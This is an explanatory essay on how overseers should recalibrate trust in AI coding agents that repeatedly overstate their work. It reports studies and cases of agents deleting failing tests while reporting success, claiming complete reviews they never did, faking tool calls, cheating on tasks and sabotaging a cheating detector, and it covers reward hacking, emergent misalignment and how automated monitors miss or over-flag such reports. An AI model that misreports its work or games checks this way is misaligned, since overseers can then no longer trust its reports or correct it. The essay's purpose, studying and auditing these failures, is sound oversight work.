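# How overseers should update trust in AI agents after repeated minor dishonesty

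## What trust, authority and minor dishonesty mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that follows instructions and uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A coding agent, for instance, edits files, runs tests and then writes a work report, its own account of what it did and found. The overseer is the person or organisation that decides what the agent may do and how to check its work. Work reports sometimes contain small falsehoods, and when these recur, the overseer has to decide what to change in response.

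*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reproduces a typical example of minor dishonesty. An agent was asked to update a program's integration tests, which check that the program's parts work together. One test was failing, and the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers, the agent noted the deletion and added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". It then wrote the user a summary with a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted".

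One missing test is a small loss that a programmer can usually restore in minutes, but only after noticing it, which is the hard part. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers increasingly hand over a task and read the report without having followed the steps. An agent that resumes the work in a later session relies on the same report, so a false statement in it can affect a lot of later work before anyone checks.

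Suppose this happens several times. The overseer could cut the agent's authority sharply, on the view that dishonesty reveals character. Few managers would give a colleague access to the production database after they marked deleted work as done. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), writes that he would consider a human colleague "pathologically dishonest" for overselling work and hiding problems as often as the AI models he uses do. Alternatively, the overseer could adjust the agent's authority in proportion to the harm done and to what the evidence supports. The harm was small, and if most comparable agents occasionally do the same thing, the overseer learns little about this one from a false tick, while a large cut in authority delays useful work until somebody approves it.

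Greenblatt next says that correlations that hold among people need not hold among AIs, which is the best argument for a proportionate response. Inferring large betrayals from small lies assumes that one character produces both. Much of the case for a large cut in trust depends on whether a language model has any such common cause, which is an empirical question.

The argument about character also goes wrong if every false sentence counts as a lie. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower term, overclaiming. An agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action, or a level of completion, that its own record contradicts, such as reading a file it never opened. Applying this test requires no inference about intent, and it doesn't matter whether the task succeeded. For a statement to be a lie, the agent must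 have reason to believe it is false and must make it in a way that would mislead the reader. In the case of the deleted test, the agent overclaimed and, given its reasoning text, very probably lied.

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The report was false, but nothing in the account suggests that the agent had reason to think so at the time.

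Minor dishonesty covers overclaims, misleading omissions and lies whose direct harm is small and reversible. An overclaim counts even without proof of intent, so the term is a little unfair to an agent that was only confused. Serious misconduct is deliberate action against the overseer's interests that causes large or irreversible harm, such as sabotage.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and authority

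Trustworthiness is a fact about how the agent will behave. Trust is the overseer's expectation that the agent will do what the overseer asked and report on it truthfully. Reliance is how the overseer then acts on a report, for example by merging the code without opening the log. Delegated authority is the set of actions the agent may take without prior approval.

Everyday speech runs these together. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, set out to separate them for people at work. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor it. Holding that attitude costs nothing. Risk begins when a supervisor acts on it, say by letting an employee handle an important account. In their model the supervisor compares the level of trust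 with the perceived risk of that particular step, and takes the step only if trust is the greater. (Trust in the sense used here is the expectation inside their definition. The willingness shows up in the authority an overseer grants.)

If that model is right, trust and authority can change independently. An overseer whose trust has slipped a little may sensibly let an agent keep reformatting documentation, where a mistake takes minutes to fix, but withdraw its right to delete customer records, which was barely acceptable to begin with. An overseer may also reduce an agent's authority without trusting it less, because the stakes have risen. Mayer and colleagues observe that people cooperate without trust where outside controls would punish deceit. An overseer can likewise keep using an agent whose reports it doubts, provided that audits cover what matters. An audit checks a work report against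 logs, files or test results, without relying on the agent's word.

The standard account of how much to trust a machine comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust and leads to misuse. For example, after the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Trust below that level is distrust and leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit. If one in ten of an agent's reports is false, an overseer who expects every report to be true overtrusts the agent, and one who redoes all its work by hand probably distrusts it.

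In *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) argues that teams of people and AI systems should aim for calibrated trust, not simply more trust. Needless monitoring slows the team and adds to everyone's workload. Kox also stresses that calibration is never finished, because an agent's trustworthiness changes with circumstances.

Lee and See add three finer distinctions that matter more for language models than they did for autopilots. Resolution is how well trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if an overseer trusts an agent that misreports one job in fifty about as much as an agent that misreports one in five. Functional specificity means trusting particular functions separately instead of the system as a whole. For example, an agent's statements about which files it changed may deserve more belief than its statements that a fix works. Temporal specificity means adjusting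 trust as capability changes. An overseer who assigns a single level of trust to the whole agent makes none of these distinctions.

The basis for the trust also matters. Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of candidates to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within some domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the trusting party. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, and one sign of it is that words match actions. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For automation, Lee and See map ability onto performance (what the system does), benevolence onto purpose (why its designers built it) and integrity onto process (how it operates).

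A false completion claim could reflect on any of these. The agent may have misread the test output, which is a failure of ability. It may have known the work was unfinished and written otherwise, which looks like a failure of integrity. Or it may have been working against the overseer, which would also be a failure of benevolence and a more serious problem than the false claim itself. The claim looks the same in all three cases, but the first calls for clearer tools, the second for more audits and the third for fewer permissions.

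Benevolence is the hardest dimension of trust to apply to an AI agent. For an autopilot, the designers' intent was a reasonable substitute. But a language model acquires its tendencies in training, and these can differ from what its developer wanted. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude's behaviour might not always match this description. A developer's published intentions are therefore not very strong evidence of a model's purpose.

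### Why an agent is not an employee

The vocabulary of character comes from judging people. An agent differs from a person in ways that change what a bad record means.

*AI Identity* (2026) treats two deployments of the same weights, the learned numbers that produce a model's behaviour, as one identity at the level of the model, and notes that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. One instance's false report is therefore evidence about every instance with the same set-up, whereas a human clerk's lie is hardly evidence about other clerks. Other instances may also be making similar false reports at the same moment, for the same reason. Askell and Carlsmith similarly write that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game", where an isolated dishonesty can damage trust far beyond the conversation in which it occurred.

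But copies of one model don't all behave alike. A copy with a different initial prompt might have very different goals, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026). Behavior also varies with the task. Greenblatt saw overselling mostly on large or difficult jobs and on work that a program can't easily check, and Smyth and colleagues found that rates differed between models and between scenarios. A poor record on large file reviews is therefore only partly informative about how an agent will behave on short bug fixes.

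Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) observes that different instances have separate contexts and share no memory, and that many exist just long enough to finish one subtask. An employee whose manager catches a padded report remembers the conversation and may worry about the job, but the next instance of an agent remembers nothing unless somebody writes the incident into its instructions or the developer uses it in training. Cutting an agent's authority therefore teaches it little by default, but can limit the damage from its next actions. An overseer should judge the cut by how well it does that, not by what the agent deserves.

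New versions complicate the record further. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.6 was significantly less prone than Opus 4.5 to stopping early and claiming to have finished, though the problem persisted. An update might also make things worse. Askell and Carlsmith report that training a model on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is, so overseers should not assume that an update changed only what the developer intended. The old record is still some evidence about the updated model, but how much weight to give it is a judgement call.

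For these reasons, a track record belongs to a configuration, meaning a given model version with given instructions and tools, doing a given kind of task. Authority is separate from the configuration. *AI Identity* describes it as a grant that a person or organisation makes and that any model or agent can hold, so an overseer can narrow the grant and keep the agent. Similarly, *How to Count AIs* observes that founders happily hire stock clerks who don't share their goals, because clerks have too little authority to redirect the firm.

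### Two expectations

Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until someone adds what for. Two kinds of trust are important to an overseer: expecting an agent's routine work reports to be true, and expecting the agent not to commit serious misconduct.

Fifty audits give an overseer fifty direct observations of whether an agent's reports are true. They may give none of what the agent would do with a real opportunity for sabotage, so the overseer has to infer that from other behaviour. A dozen minor false reports clearly make it less likely that the next report is true. They make good conduct in serious matters less likely only to the extent that minor dishonesty and serious misconduct share a cause. Greenblatt suspects that overselling comes from a jumble of habits that training accidentally rewarded. He doesn't think it reflects intentional sabotage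 or coherent hostile goals, but he still regards it as a sign of serious problems.

An agent's false reports can affect what it is permitted to do as well as how closely its work is checked. Suppose an agent may merge its own code whenever it reports that the tests passed. A false report can then put broken code into the product even if the agent meant no harm, so the overseer has grounds to withdraw that permission without judging the agent's character. Access to payment credentials is different because the main risk is deliberate misuse, and a false report about tests is only indirect evidence of that risk. The same run of small falsehoods could therefore justify removing the merge permission without settling whether the agent should have access to the credentials.

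### A worked case

A hypothetical coding agent files 400 work reports a month. Its overseer audits a random 50 and finds that 6 contain a false claim of completion, meaning the agent reported work as finished when the logs show it was not. The direct harm was small and reversible each time, and nobody has seen the agent do anything worse. In this example, comparable agents make such a claim in about 5% of their reports.

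Six bad reports in 50 is 12%, while at the 5% rate the overseer would have expected two or three. If 12% also holds for the 350 reports that nobody audited, about 42 more false claims went through that month. That extrapolation is reasonable only because the overseer drew the sample at random. If it had picked reports that looked suspicious, it could infer little about the rest from six bad ones.

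An overseer who believes that dishonesty reveals character sees an agent that misled them six times in a small sample, while one more concerned with proportion sees three or four more false claims than usual, all easy to fix. Both readings depend on the 5% figure, which is an assumption. Published rates vary widely. Zhang found severe overselling in under 2% of coding sessions in one public dataset, while Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in more than a third of the work reports they sampled. An overseer who used the wrong rate for comparison could find the same six reports alarming or better than average.

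## Establishing what the agent misreported and how unusual that is

The overseer has to know what was wrong with each of the six bad reports in fifty before comparing that rate with any published one. A miscounted list of files and an invented test result are both false statements, but they call for different responses, and a base rate for one is a poor guide to the other.

### Checking one suspect report

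An overseer should start with the agent's exact words and find the log entry that can confirm or refute them. The entry has to concern the same file, version and conditions as the claim, because many false reports rest on a true fact about the wrong thing. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for an older version of the code, and the fix wasn't running yet. An overseer who searched the log for a passing health check would have found one and accepted the report.

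Later evidence can also make a true report look false. If tests fail on Friday, Wednesday's report that they passed may still have been true, because someone could have changed the code on Thursday. Yang and colleagues used later checks only where the target, conditions and state of the work matched the original claim. They also didn't call a claim unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. They collected 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded or corrected, and 56 of these stayed unresolved because the records didn't establish the state of the work. Overseers should expect some unresolved claims and count them separately.

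The log should come from the software that runs the agent, since an agent that can write to its own log can falsify it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a cybersecurity test. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

If the log contradicts the claim, the overseer should next check whether the agent had the contrary evidence when it wrote the report. A language model works from its context, the text currently loaded into it, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Smyth and colleagues treat content as read only once it enters the context through a tool call, so seeing a file's name in a directory listing doesn't count as reading the file. The overseer can apply the same rule to a single report by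 checking whether the failing test's output reached the agent in full before it wrote the report.

Long sessions and delegation complicate this. In a long session, the software may compress older material to make room, so evidence that was once in the agent's context may be gone by the time it writes its summary. Agents also delegate to subagents, which are other instances of a model that do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". When such a claim is false, the main agent repeats a falsehood that nothing in its own context contradicts, though it could have checked.

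The overseer should then check whether the agent disclosed the gap. This means reading everything the agent delivered, including any file it saved beside its final message, because the reader can learn about a gap admitted in either place. The prominence of the admission also matters. In his Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt describes asking an agent to convert some code to run asynchronously. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, left the program using the old ones, and described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. That description was arguably accurate, but a reader would not have learned from it that the conversion hadn't happened. A reasonable test is whether someone who read only the report would know what was left to do.

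The last check is of what the agent believed, and it is the only one that needs the agent's cooperation. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, separates lying from being wrong by asking about the same fact both neutrally, to establish what the model believes, and in a situation that gives the model a reason to answer falsely. An answer under pressure counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's neutral answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken rather than lying.

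An overseer can adapt this to a work report by copying the session as it stood just before the agent wrote the report. Some copies get a question that doesn't hint at a preferred answer, such as "Which of the tests named in the task currently pass?" Others get the original request for a completion summary, perhaps with a remark that the release is waiting for it. Suppose nine of ten copies given the neutral question name the failing test, and eight of ten given the original request report that everything passes. That is fairly strong evidence of lying, because the agent could evidently state the truth but tended not to when somebody wanted good news. If the copies given the neutral question also report a pass, a mistake is more likely. If their answers split evenly, the agent had no stable belief to contradict.

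An agent's admission under questioning is weaker evidence than it looks that the agent knew its report was wrong, because the question itself can produce that knowledge. Greenblatt found that an agent asked whether it had completed the full instructions would typically answer at once that it hadn't, but he isn't sure the model had this understanding while it was writing the report. Denials don't prove much either. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their own attempted cheating, the models did not consistently acknowledge it. If the agent's reasoning text survives, it is usually better evidence than any answer, because the agent wrote it before anyone raised the subject.

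### Sorting the result

With these checks done, the overseer can put the report into one of five classes: honest error, unsupported certainty, omission, overclaim or lie.

An honest error is a false statement that nothing in the agent's context contradicted. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and told the user it was "already on that PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes awaiting approval). Somebody had merged that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed. This was an honest error if the agent hadn't checked the pull request's status since the merge, but not if an earlier tool result showed that it had been merged. When the log is incomplete, nobody can tell which happened.

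Unsupported certainty means that the agent stated as fact something its evidence only suggested. For example, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung on the user's next attempt. The agent had really run the test, but the test hadn't involved the real program's services. Overseers usually can't tell whether the agent overestimated its test or knew the test was weak and worded its report to avoid saying so.

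A misleading omission leaves out something the reader plainly needed to know. Greenblatt had several agents work in parallel on improving a score, then asked another to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had scored so well because it cheated. The merging agent didn't point this out, and he wasted time tuning the result, but when he asked, it immediately confirmed the cheating. To decide whether an omission misleads, auditors must judge what the reader would have wanted to know, and two careful auditors may disagree on that more often than on whether the agent opened a file.

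An overclaim, a statement that the agent's own record contradicts, is the easiest of the five to establish. An agent in Yang and colleagues' collection reported "7 locations updated" with a new tooltip and included a chart button in the list. In the log, the agent imported the tooltip's code into that file but never attached it to the button. The log alone is not enough to tell whether the agent lost track of one item or padded the list.

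To call a false report a lie, the overseer also needs evidence that the agent believed it was false. To stop an agent from quitting early, Greenblatt let it exit only by printing a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. The instructions were to print the statement only when it was true, but agents sometimes printed it when it wasn't. Greenblatt calls the statement "clearly a lie", yet he writes in the same essay that he hasn't seen AIs, or at least Anthropic's, lie directly and in an obviously intentional way. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless a statement can be a lie without obvious intent. The agent may have printed the false statement only to exit, without trying to persuade anyone.

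The classes overlap, since a lie about finished work is also an overclaim. It is best to log what the record shows separately from what the evidence suggests the agent believed, because usually only the first can be compared with published rates. Honest errors and unsupported certainty don't belong in a count of minor dishonesty, although they are good reasons to check the next report. In the worked case, the logs contradicted all six completion claims, so the six reports can so far be classed only as overclaims.

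### How often agents misreport their work

The most controlled measurement is OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026. They gave agents five file-review jobs: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service's security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. In each job, they asked the agent to review every file and report how it had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context, so lack of room couldn't explain why an agent skipped some. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

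The scoring was generous, counting a file as touched if a single line unique to it reached the agent. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. The agent admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, didn't mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409. Counting both omissions and false claims, 622 of the 774 reports (80.4%) were misleading.

Whether omissions count as misreporting changes which models look honest. Grok 4.6 explicitly overclaimed in 8 of its 100 runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 36. But Grok left out the gap in another 54 runs, which Opus 5 never did, so Grok misled its reader in 62 runs in total, compared with 36 for Opus 5. An overseer who logs only explicit false claims would wrongly judge Grok the more honest of the two.

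Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files to see what the false reports concealed. Runs that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, and runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their readers knew there was more to check. An overseer who scores agents only on defects found will rank the agents that admitted an incomplete review below those that lied about it.

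These rates come from jobs that the researchers deliberately made demanding, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. I would expect an agent making one-line fixes to mislead people far less often.

Figures from real sessions are lower. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and took one report from each where they could. One annotator compared every report with the log that preceded it, and a second verified the labels. Of the 435 reports that qualified, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 contained three or more.

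In a separate classification of 339 claims that agents had conceded were false, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported an observation, such as a count, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% attributed evidence to the wrong file or version. Some claims fell into more than one category. These proportions describe falsehoods that a user noticed, so subtler ones are probably under-represented.

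Zhang, at the research organisation Transluce, also used SWE-chat and arrived at 1.8%. She used a language model to check each session for overselling and then classify whether the case was severe. Severe cases were either flagrant (blatant and persistent, or showing malicious intent) or consequential, such as pushing unreviewed code straight to production. The rate was 0.1% in Transluce's own coding sessions.

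In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and found 16,118. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of those episodes and violated an explicit instruction in 38.33%.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists how often agents running on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

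| Study | What counted | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Hiding or denying that the review was incomplete | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All 1,140 runs | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 real work reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreporting its own work | 16,118 episodes of developer pushback | 22.6% |
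| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 public sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 3,627 Transluce sessions | 0.1% |
| Faisal, on Gray Swan's tracker | Cheating on the task | Test runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model |

### Why the rates differ, and which one to use

The most instructive comparison is between Yang and colleagues' figure of 37.2% and Zhang's figure of 1.8%, because both come from the same public collection. Yang and colleagues counted reports, while Zhang counted sessions. A session can contain many reports, so it has more chances to include a false one, and Zhang's figure should be the higher of the two if the studies defined misreporting the same way. Most of the twentyfold difference therefore has to come from their definitions. Yang and colleagues included any claim that went beyond its evidence, while Zhang included only flagrant or consequential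 overselling. The samples and judges also differed, but probably not by enough to matter much here.

Tang and colleagues' 22.58% is the share of complaints that were about a false report, not the share of sessions that had one. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, and fewer than 18 sessions in 100 if some had more than one. The true number of false reports could be much larger, because developers couldn't complain about false reports they never noticed.

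The same denominator makes the trend Tang and colleagues found hard to interpret. Misreporting grew as a share of episodes while the overall rate of episodes fell. If complaints drop from 100 to 50 per thousand sessions and complaints about false reports drop from 20 to 14, the share rises from 20% to 28% even though false reports have become rarer.

Gray Swan's tracker measures cheating, which is different from false reporting because an agent can admit that it cheated or exaggerate honest work. The tracker is useful for choosing between models, but an overseer shouldn't use its numbers as the expected rate of false reports. Small differences between models' scores also mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

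Most of these figures describe models that developers have since replaced. Among the proprietary models in OverclaimBench, Opus 5 has been succeeded by Opus 5.5, Fable 5 by Fable 5.2, the GPT-5.6 models by GPT-6.2, Grok 4.6 by Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by the Gemini 4 family. The SWE-chat sessions in Tang and colleagues' study date from January to April 2026, and Greenblatt wrote mostly about Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A new version can make a large difference, as on Gray Swan's cheating measure, where Opus 5 scored 14.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, though he was less confident about overselling than about agents stopping early.

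No published figure can simply replace the 5% assumed in the worked case. The audit in that case counted false claims of completion, which is a narrower category than Yang and colleagues' and a much broader one than Zhang's. Overstated completeness made up about a third of the conceded claims that Yang and colleagues classified, and a third of 37% gives a crude estimate of about 12%. If that mix holds for ordinary reports, an agent with false completion claims in 12% of its reports is unremarkable. But the mix comes from claims that users happened to challenge, and reports with several false claims would push the estimate up, so the calculation mainly shows how uncertain the 5% is.

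The overseer would get a better comparison by auditing other agents itself, on the same kind of task and with the same definitions. Fifty reports from each of two or three alternative agents would be more useful than any number in the table.

### How false alarms inflate the count

Checking 400 reports a month by hand is expensive, so many overseers will have another model do the first pass. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the log that preceded it, picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the log and returns a judgement with the evidence. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, using their own annotations as the right answers.

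FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. Given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. FaithDetector's percentages imply 421 correct alarms, 42 false alarms, and 63 missed unfaithful claims. The false alarms came from 1,872 faithful claims, a rate of 2.2%.

In one of them, an agent reported that an installation command had generated a particular file. The log showed that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the command succeeded. The command normally creates this file, so the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked afterward that the file was there.

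A false-alarm rate of 2.2% matters more when the agent is more honest. About a fifth of the claims in this test were unfaithful, so few of the alarms were false. If only 1% of an agent's claims were unfaithful, then out of 1,000 claims FaithDetector would catch about 9 of the 10 unfaithful ones and raise about 22 false alarms. The overseer would see about 31 apparent incidents, three times the true number, and seven in ten would be false alarms.

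If the error rates are known, the overseer can correct for them:

true rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If 5% of claims trigger alarms, the estimated true rate is (0.05 − 0.022) ÷ (0.870 − 0.022), or about 3.3%. Above a true rate of roughly 15%, the alarm rate understates the true rate instead of overstating it, because missed claims outnumber false alarms.

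Counting by report makes the inflation worse, since one false alarm is enough to mark a whole report as bad. The test reports averaged nearly six checkable claims each. If false alarms strike claims independently, an agent that never made an unfaithful claim would still have about 12% of its reports flagged. That is six in fifty, the same number as in the worked case. There the logs confirmed all six, but an overseer who had counted raw alarms could have built the entire case against the agent out of the detector's mistakes. (False alarms probably cluster in certain reports, which would lower the figure somewhat.)

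Tang and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Their first automated pass flagged 29,896 episodes, and a second pass that checked each against its evidence kept 16,118. When they inspected 100 of the first flags by hand, they found that some were for behaviour the developer hadn't minded, and others were for agent failures that the log didn't contain enough information to judge. Two experts who reviewed a sample of the remaining episodes estimated that 93% were correctly flagged.

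Automated reviewers can also err in the agent's favour. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were sometimes persuaded by the write-up they were checking, and were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for. Smyth and colleagues reduced this risk by using ordinary code to list the files the agent had touched. Their judge, another language model, then only had to compare the agent's wording with that list. An overseer can do the same for test results, file changes and deployments. Whatever the method, a person should confirm each alarm against the log before it counts as an incident, and read a random sample of the reports that raised no alarm.

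### Why agents oversell

Greenblatt's explanation, from April 2026, is that training rewards apparent success. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores an agent's attempts at many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. On a task that is hard to check, the grader may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing description of it. An agent that skips the part most likely to fail, and doesn't mention it, can then outscore one that attempts it and admits failure.

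The overselling he saw on large, hard-to-check jobs fits this, as do the agents' reluctance to test a whole system end to end and their preference for narrow tests they could be confident of passing. He acknowledges that all of this comes from one person's unusually difficult projects, and he inferred the role of training from the agents' behaviour without observing the training itself.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish two ways such training could go wrong. In specification gaming, the grader can't tell a complete job from a report that sounds complete, so the agent learns to satisfy the grader. In goal misgeneralisation, the grader may work well, but the training tasks are so easy that the agent always does what it reports. Training then never separates doing the work from reporting it, and the difference appears only when the work becomes tedious. Graders that inspect the log would help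 with specification gaming, but fixing goal misgeneralisation would also require longer and duller training tasks.

There is some direct support for the role of grading. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, which suggests that a narrow correction doesn't spread very far. Grading could still explain the false claims, because admitting that a task is impossible is different from admitting that one stopped halfway through a feasible task. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training pressure causes overclaiming.

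One rival explanation is that the agent isn't capable enough to keep track of what it has done. Greenblatt thinks limited ability accounts for part of what he saw, such as agents relaxing a task's constraints because they hadn't understood them. If it were the main cause, more capable models should give more accurate reports. Smyth and colleagues found no such effect within the Claude or GPT families when a review was incomplete, which counts against this explanation.

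Agents may also overclaim because they rush to finish before they run out of context. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task done just before its context filled up, and suspected that training had penalised runs that hit the limit. This can't fully explain the overclaiming either, because the OverclaimBench files fitted into every model's context, and agents that had read less than a tenth of them claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of them.

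Agents also mislead each other. Greenblatt describes agents that were wrong about something important, apparently because they had believed another agent's write-up. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, the agents covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

These causes can operate together, but they produce different patterns in an overseer's logs. False reports that cluster late in long sessions suggest context limits, and splitting the work into shorter tasks may be enough to reduce such reports. If they cluster in work that no program checks, regardless of session length, apparent success is the more likely cause, and auditing that work will help much more than shortening tasks.

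## Whether small falsehoods predict serious misconduct

An overseer who finds six overclaims in fifty reports may worry less about those reports than about what the same agent would do with the company's payment credentials. The argument for worrying rests on three premises:

1. Some disposition in the agent, such as indifference to misleading people, causes both its small falsehoods and any serious misconduct.
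2. The disposition holds across situations, so an agent that has it when summarising test results also has it when handling payments.
3. The disposition survives when the stakes rise.

Small falsehoods predict serious misconduct only if three conditions hold, at least roughly. First, the two must share a cause. If an agent oversells its work only because graders rewarded confident coding summaries, its false reports have no cause in common with sabotage. Second, a disposition to mislead must show up in work that overseers can check, and it might appear only in work that nobody can. Third, the disposition must persist when the stakes are high. An agent might mislead people only when little depends on it, just as many people who pad an expense claim would never empty the company's account.

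### Whether one cause can produce both

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The resulting model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes expressing a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, although nothing like that appeared in the training examples. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Its size depends a lot on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance.

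Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, looked for the same effect on honesty. They fine-tuned small open models on insecure code, mistaken maths or bad medical advice, then tested them on MASK, a benchmark for lying under pressure. On one part of the test, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on correct maths scored 56.9 for honesty, while a copy trained on mistaken maths scored 34.3. Even when bad medical advice made up just 1% of otherwise ordinary training data, the honesty score fell by 25% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

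The effect was also erratic. On DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own beliefs and reasoning, Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% when 5% of the data was bad, 30.6% at 30% and 26.7% at 50%. Some of this variation is probably noise, but if the bad data strengthened a single general tendency to deceive, the rate should have risen more steadily.

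Overclaiming is more like cheating on a task than like writing insecure code, so the most relevant experiment is one Anthropic published in November 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious users. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs.

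MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed one line of the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model trained with the new prompt still cheated almost every time, but its broader misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. An overseer who saw only the cheating would think the two models were about equally bad, even though the one trained with the original prompt was far more dangerous. The difference seems to lie in what each model learned its cheating meant, which an overseer could not learn from a log of the cheating.

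Schreiber and Goldstein asked how common emergent misalignment is. They trained one copy of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, then compared the two to cancel out the side effects of fine-tuning itself. One test had the models complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down and shooting them.

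GPT-4o became misaligned again, with the largest increase in deception, which rose by 23.1 percentage points. Among 12 open models, only two became clearly misaligned in both of two training runs, three did in one run, and seven did in neither. The misalignment tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had gained at least 90% of its new skill at writing insecure code before it became misaligned, so Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided the misalignment by stopping early.

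However, the fact that only two of the 12 models were affected shouldn't reassure anyone who uses a leading commercial agent. Both affected models have more than 200 billion weights, and misalignment increased with size across all 12 (a correlation of 0.67).

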